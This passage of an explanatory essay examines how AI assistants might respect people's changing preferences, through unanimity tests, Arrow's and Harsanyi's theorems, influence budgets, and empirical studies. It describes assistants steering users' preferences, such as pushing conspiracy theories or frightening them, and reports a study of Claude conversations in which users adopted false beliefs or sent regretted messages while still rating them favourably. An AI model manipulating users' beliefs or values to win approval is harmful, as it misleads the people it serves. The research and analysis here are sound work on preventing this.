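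The self that wanted friends might have objected to the nightly conversations because they would make a lonely life comfortable enough to continue. But that self, like Blandine's musician self, disappeared before the assistant arrived. Unless some available policy could bring it back, every self on the list has already given up on friends, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right to.

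Not every preference that has adapted should be dismissed. Someone who can no longer run may come to love swimming, and nobody should tell them that they really want to run. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has argued that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that the person's own endorsement can distinguish those worth pursuing. This test works well for the swimmer but helps less with the lonely newcomer, because the attitudes they would use to endorse their solitude may also have adapted.

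### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin used the term *spurious unanimity* for agreement that arises because people's opposite values and opposite beliefs cancel out. The same can happen to the two Alices. Suppose Alice's assistant offers to take over her food shopping. Earlier Alice wants to eat less fast food and is 80% sure the arrangement will achieve this. Later Alice wants to eat more of it and is 80% sure the arrangement will make it easier to get. Compared with doing nothing, each values the result she wants at 10 and the opposite at −10.

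By her own forecast, each expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so both say yes. But if the true probability of eating less fast food is $p$, their expected gains are

$$\text{earlier Alice: } 20p - 10$$

$$\text{later Alice: } 10 - 20p$$

One Alice gains exactly what the other loses. Unless $p$ is ½, in which case neither gains anything, one of them has agreed to something that makes her worse off by her own standard. The Alices disagree about both the facts and what they want, while the two people betting on the colour of the cake disagreed only about the facts.

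The formula for UD avoids this error because it uses one set of probabilities for every self, but a designer who only asked Alice whether she approved would record approval from both selves. Learned scores could have the same defect, because they mix beliefs with preferences. If earlier Alice gives a high score to handing over the shopping, that score may already include her forecast of what will follow. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a designer could instead score events as the person would if her beliefs were correct, but the designer would then have to know which beliefs are correct.

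Averaging doesn't remove the problem either. Pettigrew combines the values of different selves but uses only the present self's beliefs. If each Alice in turn gives herself ¾ of the weight and uses her own forecast, the arrangement scores ¾ × 6 − ¼ × 6 = 3 both before and after, so it passes both times. The imaginary interview would help more because both Alices would have the same evidence and might then agree on a forecast.

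### Overruling selves that agree

Anyone who rejects a change that all of a person's selves approve, as Pettigrew does in Unhappy Parent, may be accused of paternalism. A person who wants to adopt, and who will be glad to have adopted, can reasonably ask why an assistant's designer should get to decide otherwise.

One answer would be that the person's real preferences differ from what all these selves say, but Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, argues that we can't rely on it. Thaler and Sunstein judge nudges by people's "purified" preferences, with errors of reasoning removed. But behavioural economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options, so there may be no underlying preferences for a nudge's designer to follow.

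A designer might instead call the person irrational, for example because they discount the future too heavily. Pettigrew considers someone who pays £140 a month into a pension but could pay £200. Whether a nudge towards £200 passes the original test depends on whether we remove the person's heavy discounting before the imaginary interview. Theorists disagree about whether such discounting is a mistake. If the person holds their view only because somebody misinformed them, Pettigrew would correct it. Otherwise, he thinks we should nearly always use the person's own conception of rationality.

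The charge of paternalism is strongest when the assistant obstructs the person. In Unhappy Parent, an assistant would be overruling the person if it refused to help with the adoption forms or argued against adopting whenever the subject came up. If it merely didn't bring up adoption, the person would still be free to do what they wanted. Pettigrew's conclusion is about whether a government may push someone toward a choice, so it is compatible with letting the person adopt.

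Unhappy Parent is an objection to treating the selves' agreement as sufficient, and a stronger objection to having a system maximise ParetoUD. If the person would adopt only with encouragement, ParetoUD requires the assistant to give it, rather than merely allowing it. Unhappy Parent is no objection to UD as a necessary condition, which rules out only policies that leave some self worse off.

### How the change came about

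Carroll and colleagues proposed ParetoUD partly to avoid having to say which kinds of influence are legitimate. Nora Ammann addresses that question in *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change*. On her view, whether a change in someone's values is legitimate depends on the process that produced it and, roughly, on how far the person directed that process. Two assistants could therefore produce the same preferences in a user, and only one of them might have acted acceptably.

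A condition of this kind would handle Charlie's case more sensibly. We could reject the scare and allow the reminder, even though both Charlies score the two equally, because the scare works by making him anxious rather than by telling him anything he could assess.

Letting the person judge the process too, by asking which preferences they would prefer to have, may only raise the same problem again. Pettigrew (2021) explains in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that people's preferences about their preferences often change at the same time as the preferences themselves. Someone who is child-free may want to remain a person who puts friends first, and after adopting may be glad to have become a person who puts the child first. The anxious Charlie may likewise think that he used to be careless and that somebody ought to have frightened him sooner.

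We could also require the earlier self to consent to the process, which would catch many cases of manipulation. But people change in ways they couldn't have agreed to in advance because they didn't yet understand them, as when a history course changes a student's politics. A strict requirement of prior consent would rule out much of education, and a loose one would leave the designer to decide which changes the earlier self would have accepted.

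A legitimate process would not settle every case either. Suppose the person in Unhappy Parent has read widely and talked to dozens of parents, including unhappy ones. Nobody has pressured this person, who asks their assistant for encouragement because they know they tend to put things off. Their values will change through the ordinary experience of bringing up a child. Nothing about this process is manipulative, so if the assistant should still withhold encouragement, the reason has to be that a life valued at 12 is worse than one valued at 120.

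## Weaker rules: weighing selves, capping losses, limiting influence

Anyone who rejects adoption because 12 is worse than 120 is weighing one self against another, which the unanimity test avoids. Designers may have to do the same when selves disagree, since Carroll and colleagues expect that in many settings only inaction will pass their test. But a rule that decides more cases has to give up some desirable properties, and a theorem Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits which ones it can keep.

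### What Arrow's theorem leaves to give up

Suppose someone's views about where to live change twice. At 25 they rank the city first, then the suburbs, then a village. At 45 their order is suburbs, village, city, and at 65 it is village, city, suburbs. Two of the three selves prefer the city to the suburbs, two prefer the suburbs to the village, and two prefer the village to the city. So wherever this person lived, an assistant that followed the majority of selves would recommend moving.

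Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions he used, which for selves become:

- The rule works whatever the selves' rankings turn out to be.
- It always produces a full ranking of the options, possibly with ties.
- If every self strictly prefers one option to another, so does the full ranking.
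- No single self always gets its way.
- The order of two options depends only on how the selves rank those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).

With at least three options and two selves, no rule meets all five conditions. The unanimity test and Bernheim and Rangel's relation do not meet the full-ranking condition. Initial reward and final reward always follow one self's preferences.

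We could instead limit the rankings the rule has to handle. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting works for an odd number of voters if each has a favourite point on a shared scale and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Selves who disagree only about how many evenings a week to practise the guitar might fit this description, and the middle self's favourite would then win. But an assistant that can produce new selves can change which self is in the middle.

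The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to applying the theorem to moral values, because a value's ranking of the options can't change the way a voter's can. The same objection could be made about selves, since a θ with different preferences would be a different θ. But a company chooses its rule before it knows its users, so the rule has to handle whatever preferences their selves turn out to have.

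Replacing rankings with scores doesn't solve the problem either. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains even if we know how strongly each individual prefers one option to another, unless we can compare those strengths between individuals. If later Alice can score options out of 5 or out of 100 without changing her opinions, a rule can't treat the size of her scores as meaningful. A designer who wants a complete ranking that respects unanimity, without putting one self in charge, must therefore compare the selves or let other options affect the order of a pair.

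Selves might be able to compare their evaluations by using shared words. If every self grades the options as "good", "acceptable" or "poor", ranking the options by their median grade meets versions of all Arrow's conditions when the number of selves is odd and at least three. The comparison fails if the selves mean different things by the words, as Cheragh's selves would once her literary standards had risen.

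Another idea, which goes back to John Harsanyi, is to ask people about *extended preferences*, such as whether they would rather live as the parent in one life or as the childless self in another. The parent and the childless self may answer differently, so their answers have to be combined. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) shows that combining them leads to a problem related to Arrow's, and recommends giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives.

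### Why a combined score has to be a sum

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if we accept some conditions on choices under risk, only one kind of combined score is possible. Each self must judge lotteries by their expected scores, and so must the combined ranking. If every self is indifferent between two lotteries, the combined ranking must be indifferent too. The selves must also agree about probabilities, which rules out bets like the one on the colour of the cake. The combined value of a policy is then

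$$V(\pi) = c + \sum_\theta w_\theta\, EU_\theta(\pi)$$

where $c$ is a constant and the weights $w_\theta$ are the same for every policy.

A small example shows where the sum comes from. Suppose policy A gives an earlier self 4 and a later self 0, policy B gives them 0 and 4, policy C gives both 0, and policy D gives both 4. A coin toss between A and B gives each self an expected score of 2, and so does a coin toss between C and D. Both selves are indifferent between the tosses, so the combined values must satisfy V(A) + V(B) = V(C) + V(D). If we set V(C) to zero, the value of helping both selves is the value of helping the first plus the value of helping the second.

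Under Harsanyi's conditions, a plan gets no bonus for sharing the gains equally among the selves. Multiplying the selves' gains, which favoured a balanced plan for the guitar evenings, therefore violates those conditions. A designer who cares about balance has a reason to reject the conditions.

A weighted sum can rank options on which selves disagree, which the unanimity test cannot do. But the designer has to choose the weights, which Harsanyi's theorem does not specify. If encouraging Derek gives his ambitious self 100 and the poet −100, equal weights produce a tie. With unequal weights, the self with more weight determines the result. Pettigrew's weighted average has the same form, except that a different later self scores each life.

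### Giving every self the same range

In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) propose a way to set the weights. They first examine two criteria economists use to judge the welfare of people with present bias. The Pareto criterion leaves many plans unranked. Long-run utility, which O'Donoghue and Rabin used, ranks them all but can miss a Pareto improvement.

For example, suppose someone without present bias values next year's pleasures at 0.8 of this year's. One plan gives a pleasure of 4 this year and 5 next year, and another gives nothing this year and 10 next year. This year's self values both plans at 8. If next year's self gives no weight to past pleasures, it values them at 5 and 10. The second plan is then a Pareto improvement, but long-run utility is 8 for both.

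A little algebra explains the failure. Let $L_t$ be long-run utility counted from time $t$ onwards, and let $U_t$ be the value that the self at time $t$ places on the same pleasures, with its present bias. Then

$$L_t = u(t) + \delta L_{t+1}, \qquad U_t = u(t) + \beta\delta L_{t+1}$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$L_t = U_t + (1-\beta)\,\delta\, L_{t+1}$$

Applying this repeatedly turns long-run utility into one of Harsanyi's sums, in which each self has $(1-\beta)\delta$ times the weight of the self before it. In the cinema example, the weights are 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛. The four selves value the Johnny Depp film at 6.5, 6.5, 6.5 and 13, so the weighted sum is 13, which is the film's long-run utility. Following the imaginary self in week 0 therefore gives the first self eight times the weight of the last, even though that imaginary self seemed to treat all four weeks equally. When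 β is 1, every weight after the first is zero, which is why next year's self had no influence on the comparison between 5 and 10.

Peitler and Schlag propose setting each self's worst available option to 0 and its best to 1, then adding up the selves' scores. This is how the four films come out, if a film that a self has already seen counts for nothing:

| | Film in week 1 | Film in week 2 | Film in week 3 | Film in week 4 |
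|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self in week 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.375 | 1 |
| Self in week 2 | 0 | 0.769 | 0.615 | 1 |
| Self in week 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.813 |
| Self in week 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 0.125 | 0.769 | 1.990 | 3.813 |

The Depp film wins easily. The naive user's third self still prefers the great film, but that preference now counts as a loss of 0.187 instead of a veto.

Peitler and Schlag derive this rule by relaxing Arrow's unstated assumption that removing an option never changes the order of the others. A second version of their rule relaxes independence instead, and scales each self's scores over every option that could conceivably arise. They defend taking other options into account with an example from Pearce, in which four of five children prefer the first of two options because it gives them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth child dies under the first option and lives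 under the second. If we look only at who prefers which, the first option wins by four to one. Adding options in which the other children would die shows how little the extra toy matters.

The set of available options can also distort the result. When only two options are available and no self is indifferent, every self gives one of them 1 and the other 0, so the rule becomes a majority vote. For Bob, leaving him alone and showing him conspiracy theories tie at one vote each. Adding the loud alarm, which both Bobs score at −200, changes the scales. Natural Bob then gives inaction 1 and the theories 0.48, while influenced Bob gives inaction 0.33 and the theories 1. The theories win by 1.48 to 1.33 because of an alarm that nobody wants and the system will never sound. A company could exploit this by submitting useless options. Scaling over every conceivable option would prevent that, but somebody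 would have to decide which options are conceivable.

The rule also assumes that the gap between the best and worst options matters equally to every self, even if one self finds all the options much alike. Suppose someone has £120 to spend over three dates, β is ½, there is no other discounting, and pleasure grows with the square root of spending. The rule gives about £14 to the first date, £35 to the second and £71 to the third, whereas maximising long-run utility gives £40 to each. Later dates get more because earlier selves value later spending, while later selves are assumed to be indifferent to past spending. Peitler and Schlag acknowledge that the pattern depends on this assumption and leave open whether it is plausible.

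### Weights that remember

Fixed weights stop working when a person's objectives lose value with delay at different rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates this with an agent that chooses between work and play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value for each day of delay, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth. The agent adds the two values together.

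| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table and plays again. The agent therefore plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

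Pitis proves that this is a general problem. Suppose that each objective and the combined ranking satisfy the usual conditions on choices under risk, that the combined ranking never gives the agent a reason to abandon its plan, and that it ranks two options equally whenever every objective does. If every objective matters and their discount rates can differ, no reward that depends only on the current situation and action can represent the combined ranking.

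The solution is to let the weights depend on what has already happened. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working for ever is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. To do this, it needs to store only one extra number per objective.

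An agent that always keeps to its first plan has made the first self a dictator. Pitis therefore suggests a compromise, *historical discounting*, which at each step mixes the inherited weights with those of the current self:

$$\text{new weight} = \eta \times \text{inherited weight} + (1-\eta) \times \text{current self's weight}$$

Pitis applies this to an agent who gradually comes to value play as a treat once every ten days. With η at 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which the first self values at 3.2. With η at 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which the first self values only slightly less, at 3.105. With η at 0, the agent plays for the first five days and then settles into the same ten-day pattern, which the first self values at 2.635.

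Historical discounting is one way to handle vetoes that never expire, such as that of the January self who didn't want company every evening. In a weighted sum where older selves get less weight, that self's opinion would count for less each month. The designer has to choose how quickly the weights shrink, and the selves' scores still need a common scale.

### The smallest possible disappointment

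A weighted sum can sacrifice one self completely if the others gain enough. In *Liberal parentalism*, Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2020) consider a more protective rule for a parent who can foresee how a child's preferences will change and can impose a plan. They ask when the parent may act on the parent's own view of how to balance the child's selves. They also have governments in mind.

If the child also foresees the changes, the parent can nearly always find a Pareto improvement. Heifetz and colleagues prove this for cases where choices can vary continuously and the child's own path avoids the extremes. In those cases, only rare combinations of preferences rule out an improvement, and almost any small change to those preferences makes one possible. Children who misjudge their future preferences are harder to help.

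In their example, a child has three days to finish a chore of size 3. Doing an amount $x$ in a day takes $x^2$ hours, so spreading the work out saves time, and the child values the remaining leisure. Each self gives full weight to past and present leisure and half weight to future leisure. On the first day, the naive child believes this present bias will be gone by the next day.

| | Work on days 1, 2 and 3 | Self 1 | Self 2 | Self 3 |
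|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the child expects on day 1 | 0.60, 1.20, 1.20 | 46.20 | – | – |
| What the child does if left alone | 0.60, 0.80, 1.60 | 46.04 | 57.72 | 68.44 |
| Plan with the smallest disappointment | 0.67, 0.98, 1.35 | 46.16 | 57.68 | 68.77 |
| Plan with more work on day 1 | 0.78, 0.83, 1.39 | 46.08 | 57.74 | 68.77 |

The first self expects to get its favourite plan, so any other plan is a disappointment. Even telling the child the truth lowers the first self's expected well-being, from 46.20 to 46.04. Heifetz and colleagues therefore let the parent intervene if the plan keeps the largest disappointment of any self as small as possible. If $\hat u_i$ is what self $i$ expects without intervention, the parent finds the smallest $D$ for which some plan $x$ satisfies

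$$u_i(x) - \hat u_i \ge -D \quad \text{for every self } i$$

and may impose such a plan if it also improves the parent's overall measure. Here $D$ is about 0.04. The first two selves each lose the equivalent of two or three minutes of leisure, while the third gains about 20 minutes.

But the plan in the last row is a Pareto improvement on what would really happen if the parent left the child alone, since it is better for all three selves. It fails only because Heifetz and colleagues compare it with the first self's mistaken hopes. Under UD, which uses one accurate forecast for every self, the parent could impose it without disappointing anyone.

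For the same reason, their rule can't do much about vetoes based on accurate forecasts. When every self knows what inaction would bring, inaction disappoints nobody, so $D$ is never above zero and the rule never allows a loss. It would still leave Bob and Diana alone. The rule does stop false hopes from blocking help, but it requires us to treat a disappointment of 0.04 as equally serious for each self. Heifetz and colleagues assume such comparisons are meaningful.

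### A tolerance for small losses

A designer who wants to override weak objections has to choose how large a loss to allow. With a tolerance of ε, the unanimity test becomes

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

In one version of her case, Tired Diana scored being left alone at 10 and a nudge at 5, so she would no longer block the nudge if ε were 5. Natural Bob would lose 110 from a single showing of the conspiracy theories, so the same tolerance would still let him block it. The tolerance lets the test distinguish mild objections from serious ones, which it could not do otherwise.

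However, a tolerance requires the selves to score in the same units. If tired Diana used a scale ten times as large, her scores would be 100 and 50 and the nudge would fail, even though she felt the same about it. Adding a constant to all her scores would change nothing, because only the size of the loss matters. A tolerance therefore requires less comparison between selves than Pettigrew's judgement about Unhappy Parent, which depends on the level of each self's scores. But it restores the selves' incentive to exaggerate, which unanimity had removed.

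We could avoid measuring different selves' losses in common units by capping each self's loss at, say, a twentieth of the gap between its best and worst options. But when the only options are to act or not, a self that prefers not to act loses the whole gap if we act, so the cap would rule out acting if even one self preferred not to. With more options, the result would depend on which ones the designer included.

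Small losses can also add up, so keeping a fixed list of selves no longer protects them through a series of changes. Each change can leave a self up to ε worse off, so 20 changes could leave it 20ε worse off. To prevent this, the company would have to apply the tolerance to each self's total loss since the beginning.

### Fair shares for people with several selves

An assistant may have to divide something among several people, each with more than one self. In *Fair and Efficient Division Among Families*, Bade and Segal-Halevi (2018) study families whose members must all consume the same bundle of goods. They note that their results also apply to individuals with present bias, who judge one bundle from several points in time. The published version, *Fairness for multi-self agents* (2023), is mainly about such people.

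One of their standards is the *fair-share guarantee*, under which no self of any person prefers an equal split of everything to what that person receives. They prove that an efficient division with this guarantee exists under mild conditions. The guarantee replaces the disputed inaction baseline with an equal split, and it needs no common scale because each self only compares bundles. But it requires judging that everyone has an equal claim, and it applies only when there is something to divide.

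A stricter standard, *no envy*, requires that no self of any person prefers someone else's bundle. Two people can always achieve this efficiently under standard assumptions about preferences, but three or more sometimes can't. Bade and Segal-Halevi show that people whose selves disagree may also need more money than others to avoid envy. Suppose Ben cares only about giving to charity and Carla only about buying art, while Ana has one self of each kind. If each person has £100, Ben spends it all on charity and Carla spends it all on art. Ana would need £200 to match both and avoid envy. If Ana instead got £150 of the £300 total and Ben and Carla got £75 each, she could spend £75 on each cause and no self would be envious.

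Bade and Segal-Halevi offer a compromise for cases where no efficient division is free of envy for every self. It still requires unanimity among each person's selves for the basic protection, a guaranteed fair share. The more demanding protection, freedom from envy, has to hold only for some way of combining each person's selves into a single ranking.

### Limiting the change itself

None of the rules above limits preference steering directly. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should maximise its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on how it affects them. One of these limits is an *influence budget*. Let $\pi_0$ be a baseline policy and let $d$ measure the distance between two sets of preferences. The influence of policy π at time $t$ is

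$$\Delta(t) = d\big(E_\pi[\theta_t],\; E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

which is the distance between the person's average preferences under the two policies. The system must satisfy

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for every } t$$

where $B$ is the total budget and $\delta_{\max}$ is the limit at each step.

A limit on influence distinguishes between the two guitar plans that every self scored equally. Count a casual player as 0 and a serious player as 1, and suppose the learner would otherwise have stayed casual. If the assistant suggests scales on the first evening, its influence on the second evening is 1. If it waits until the second evening in four cases out of five, its influence that evening is only 0.2. A budget of 0.5 for the two evenings would permit only the later plan, yet both plans produce a serious player by the next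 morning. Because the budget adds up influence over time, the same change uses less of it when the change comes later, so a system could put off steering the learner until the end of the period.

Kanwal and Tran intend the limit at each step to control the speed of change, but as written it limits how far the person is from the baseline at any one time. A system could move the person the full allowed distance in a single step, while slow changes over many years would eventually exceed the limit. Controlling speed would require comparing each step's influence with the previous step's.

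Averaging can also hide influence. If an assistant is equally likely to make someone fanatically for or against a political party, the average may not move, and the measured influence would then be zero. Constrained real-time reward avoids this by comparing the probabilities of whole sequences of selves, but it permits no steering.

A second condition, *reflective endorsement*, limits how dissatisfied the person may be with the course of events τ, as judged by their final preferences:

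$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Dissatisfaction is high if the final self thinks some readily available alternative would have been better. On its own, requiring low dissatisfaction would let a system win approval by changing what the final self thinks. Bob, for example, would endorse his conspiracy theories after being influenced. The influence budget helps by keeping the final self close to the one the baseline would have produced. Kanwal and Tran also mention requiring endorsement over a longer period instead of at a single moment.

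They add conditions for problems that neither limit covers. The system must not cause too much conflict between a person's immediate wants and their lasting values, or act in ways expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind their preferences. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open. Unlike the unanimity test, these rules could distinguish frightening Charlie from reminding him, if the scare moved his preferences further or gave him false beliefs about dehydration.

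Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose the measure of distance, the baseline and the size of every limit. They suggest the right baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor, which would let the system change a student as much as a tutor would. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person is already on a harmful course, as with addiction. An assistant that helped a gambler lose interest in betting could use up its budget as fast as one that turned a non-gambler into a gambler.

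## Measuring whether earlier and later selves would agree

The examples so far gave the scores for each self. A company applying the unanimity test to a real user would have to find those scores, and it could interview only the user's present self. When the company decides whether its assistant should persuade stuck Taylor to take up cooking, neither Taylor the cook nor Taylor the teacher exists. If the assistant succeeds, the company can ask the cook a year later, too late to affect the decision, but it can never ask the teacher.

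Stuck Taylor could try to predict what the other two would say, but that would mean predicting how life seems to someone with different values. The naive cinema-goer was wrong about a choice only two weeks ahead, even though their tastes hadn't changed.

### Borrowing the missing selves from other people

In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues sketch a way around this, which is to learn about a person's possible selves from other people who are already like them. It has three steps:

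1. Find people in many different states of mind and group them by state, θ.
2. For each group, use a standard method for learning preferences to estimate one reward function, $R_\theta$, that all its members share.
3. Collect histories that record each person's situation, state of mind and the system's action at every step, and use them to estimate the transition rule.

The simplest estimate for the third step is a proportion. If 200 stuck people had assistants that encouraged them to cook, and 50 of them became cooks, the estimated probability is 25%. For the second step, the company would ask working cooks to score life as a cook, life as a teacher and staying stuck, and use their answers to estimate the scores Taylor would give as a cook.

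Using other cooks' scores to estimate how Taylor would score life as a cook works only if two people can be in the same state of mind, at least in the ways that affect their scores. Working cooks are also mostly people who liked the job enough to stay. If 100 people like Taylor became cooks and 40 hated it and left, a survey of kitchens would reach only the other 60. It would miss the disappointed cook Taylor could also become, who might have vetoed the plan.

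The company also has to know which state each person is in, and it has no record of their states of mind. In 2022, Micah Carroll and three co-authors tried something similar with simulated users, inferring each user's preferences from past behaviour. They assumed that people choose an option more often the more they value it. This assumption can be badly wrong for real people. Carroll and colleagues mention that using it may lead researchers to conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose.

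Another assumption is that the same action changes everyone in the same state in the same way. Two people may both count as stuck, even though one grew up in a restaurant and needs much less persuading. The company could add such facts to the description of each state, but the number of states would grow so fast that even a million histories could provide less than one per state on average.

Finally, the histories have to include every change the system could cause. A new assistant may be able to produce selves that no earlier product could, and then nobody has the relevant history. The company would have to steer some people first to find out whether they would object to being steered. Old records can also make encouragement seem more effective than it is, if past assistants mostly encouraged people who were already keen on cooking. Assigning encouragement at random would fix this bias,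 but not the other problems.

### Telling a new self from a wavering one

If the company asks the same person twice and gets different answers, those answers don't have to come from different selves. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues is useful here because no AI system was trying to influence anyone. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would be less likely to remember them. Over several sessions, each of the 404 people in the analysis judged each repeated pair between six and ten times.

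The reversal rate of 6–20% is the share of answers that differed from a person's usual answer to the same pair of patients. It was higher when the two patients' advantages were more evenly matched. The rate doesn't distinguish a change of mind from indecision. Someone who chose patient A three times and then patient B three times has the same rate as someone who alternated between them.

Keswani and colleagues therefore also estimated how each person made decisions. They fitted a simple model to the 60 answers from each session to estimate how much weight the person gave to each of eight facts, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. They then measured how much each person's models from different sessions agreed beyond chance. They divided people at the midpoint of both measures to form four groups.

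| | Stable way of deciding | Shifting way of deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer facts over the sessions. The 55 with unstable answers but a stable way of deciding kept weighing many facts in much the same way, so their reversals look more like wavering over close cases. The 153 greatly changed how they weighed the facts from session to session. They may have treated each pair as a separate problem, or answered partly at random.

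These groups still don't show which changes an AI system should follow. People who came to rely on fewer facts may have worked out what mattered to them or may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot settle this for an individual and recommend asking people for their reasons.

They also argue that the reversals are not just random, because people reversed more often on pairs they found difficult. This is weak evidence, since random error also reverses close decisions more often than easy ones. The models fitted to one person's sessions also agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were, with a correlation of −0.12. This is better evidence of real change, because a constant level of randomness would not produce that pattern.

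Repeating a question both within a session and across sessions is another way to distinguish change from random error. If someone gives their usual answer 90% of the time and otherwise errs at random, two of their answers will differ 18% of the time, whether they are ten minutes or a week apart. If answers a week apart differed 30% of the time, the extra 12 points would be evidence of change. A company that asked only once before and once after could not make this comparison, and might mistake random error for a change in the person.

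### What a month of conversations changed

A randomised trial can partly make up for being unable to ask the selves a person might have become. Nobody can ask a user how they would have felt after a month with a different assistant, but researchers can ask similar people who spent the month with that assistant. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues allows this comparison because it randomly assigned how relationship-seeking each person's model was. The researchers also recruited 1,506 other people, who had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

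People initially found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, but most of that lead disappeared as ratings of these versions fell by 0.17 points per session on a 100-point scale and ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions scored 5.8 points higher than those who had used the avoiding ones when asked at the end about seeking AI companionship in future, after allowing for their answers at the start. A single conversation had no detectable effect on these answers a month later.

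By contrast, the estimated difference in emotional health between the two kinds of version was zero, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. For social health it was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10, so a small benefit is possible. People who discussed personal and emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

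If a company counted a wish for more companionship as the later self's approval, this trial would show that the product had created some of that approval. The company would need the comparison group to tell how much. Even knowing that the model added 5.8 points, it would still have to decide whether those points should count.

A unanimity test also requires results for each person, which an average doesn't show. An average effect of zero on emotional health could mean that the model affected nobody, or that it helped half the users and harmed the other half equally. Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's liking for the AI and distress at parting from it had risen or fallen.

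| | Distress at parting rose | Distress at parting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The spread suggests that the same kind of experience changes different people in different ways, which is a problem for a procedure that assumes shared transitions. Some of this variation must be noise, though. If both trends were random and unrelated, about a quarter of people would fall into each cell, so the 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less is unremarkable by itself. Comparing randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more ended up wanting the AI more while liking it less. When the conversations were also emotional, it was about one more for every 11.

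### Approval now and regret later

The closest non-experimental evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, collected over one week in December 2025. The researchers used a language model to look for conversations that could lead people to believe something false, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in only about one in 1,300 conversations.

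In some conversations, people seemed to have already acted on what Claude had told them. Signs of this appeared in roughly 270 conversations (0.018%) for actions and 720 (0.048%) for false beliefs. The actions group included people who had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and who came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The false beliefs group included people who had adopted conspiracy theories and, in some cases, ended relationships because of them. Most of those people still believed the theories.

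Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received more approval than average. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs two of the four researchers, adds in its summary that approval fell below average when people seemed to have acted on Claude's suggestions or adopted its value judgements. People who had acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

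A company that relied on ratings given at the time would therefore record approval in all three kinds of case. If it waited, it would discover the regret over the messages but not the problem with the conspiracy theories, because the people who believed them were still content. Influenced Bob would also be satisfied. The company couldn't tell from the data whether a nudge had produced a person's approval or the person would have approved anyway.

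Regret is harder to dismiss, since a person who regrets following Claude's advice has turned against the advice despite Claude's influence. But regret can also come from bad luck. Someone may send a sensible message, get a cruel reply and wish they had never sent it. Since the unanimity test uses expected scores, a policy that passes will still leave some people with regrets.

These data cannot show how often users come to regret what they once approved. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the person expressed it in the same conversation, so they missed anyone who regretted a message later or stopped using Claude. The people who press the rating buttons may also be unusual, as Anthropic acknowledges. The drop in approval comes from comparing different conversations. Researchers could test for regret directly by asking the same people whether they approve of a response at the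 time and again months later, and comparing them with people whose assistant was randomly assigned to respond differently.

### When continued use hides a problem

Many companies would find it easier to measure whether people keep using the product, but the simulations in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* show how this could mislead them. The simulations follow 1,000 user-assistant pairs while the values that suit the users' circumstances gradually change. At each step, the assistant's estimate of the user's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values. The user's values move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's estimate, which is always somewhat out of date, and a fraction $w$ towards the values that suit the circumstances.

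For a single pair in steadily changing circumstances, with no influence from other people, the delays settle at

$$\text{user behind circumstances} = \frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w} \text{ steps}, \qquad \text{assistant behind user} = \frac{1}{\lambda} \text{ steps}$$

At the simulations' usual settings, λ = 0.1 and $w$ = 0.05, a user whom the assistant didn't influence would be 20 steps behind. The delay is 40 steps when α is 0.1 and 120 when α is 0.5, but the assistant is 10 steps behind the user in every case. The simulated users stop using an assistant only when its picture of them seems wrong, so they are as likely to keep using it when they are 120 steps behind as when they are 40 behind.

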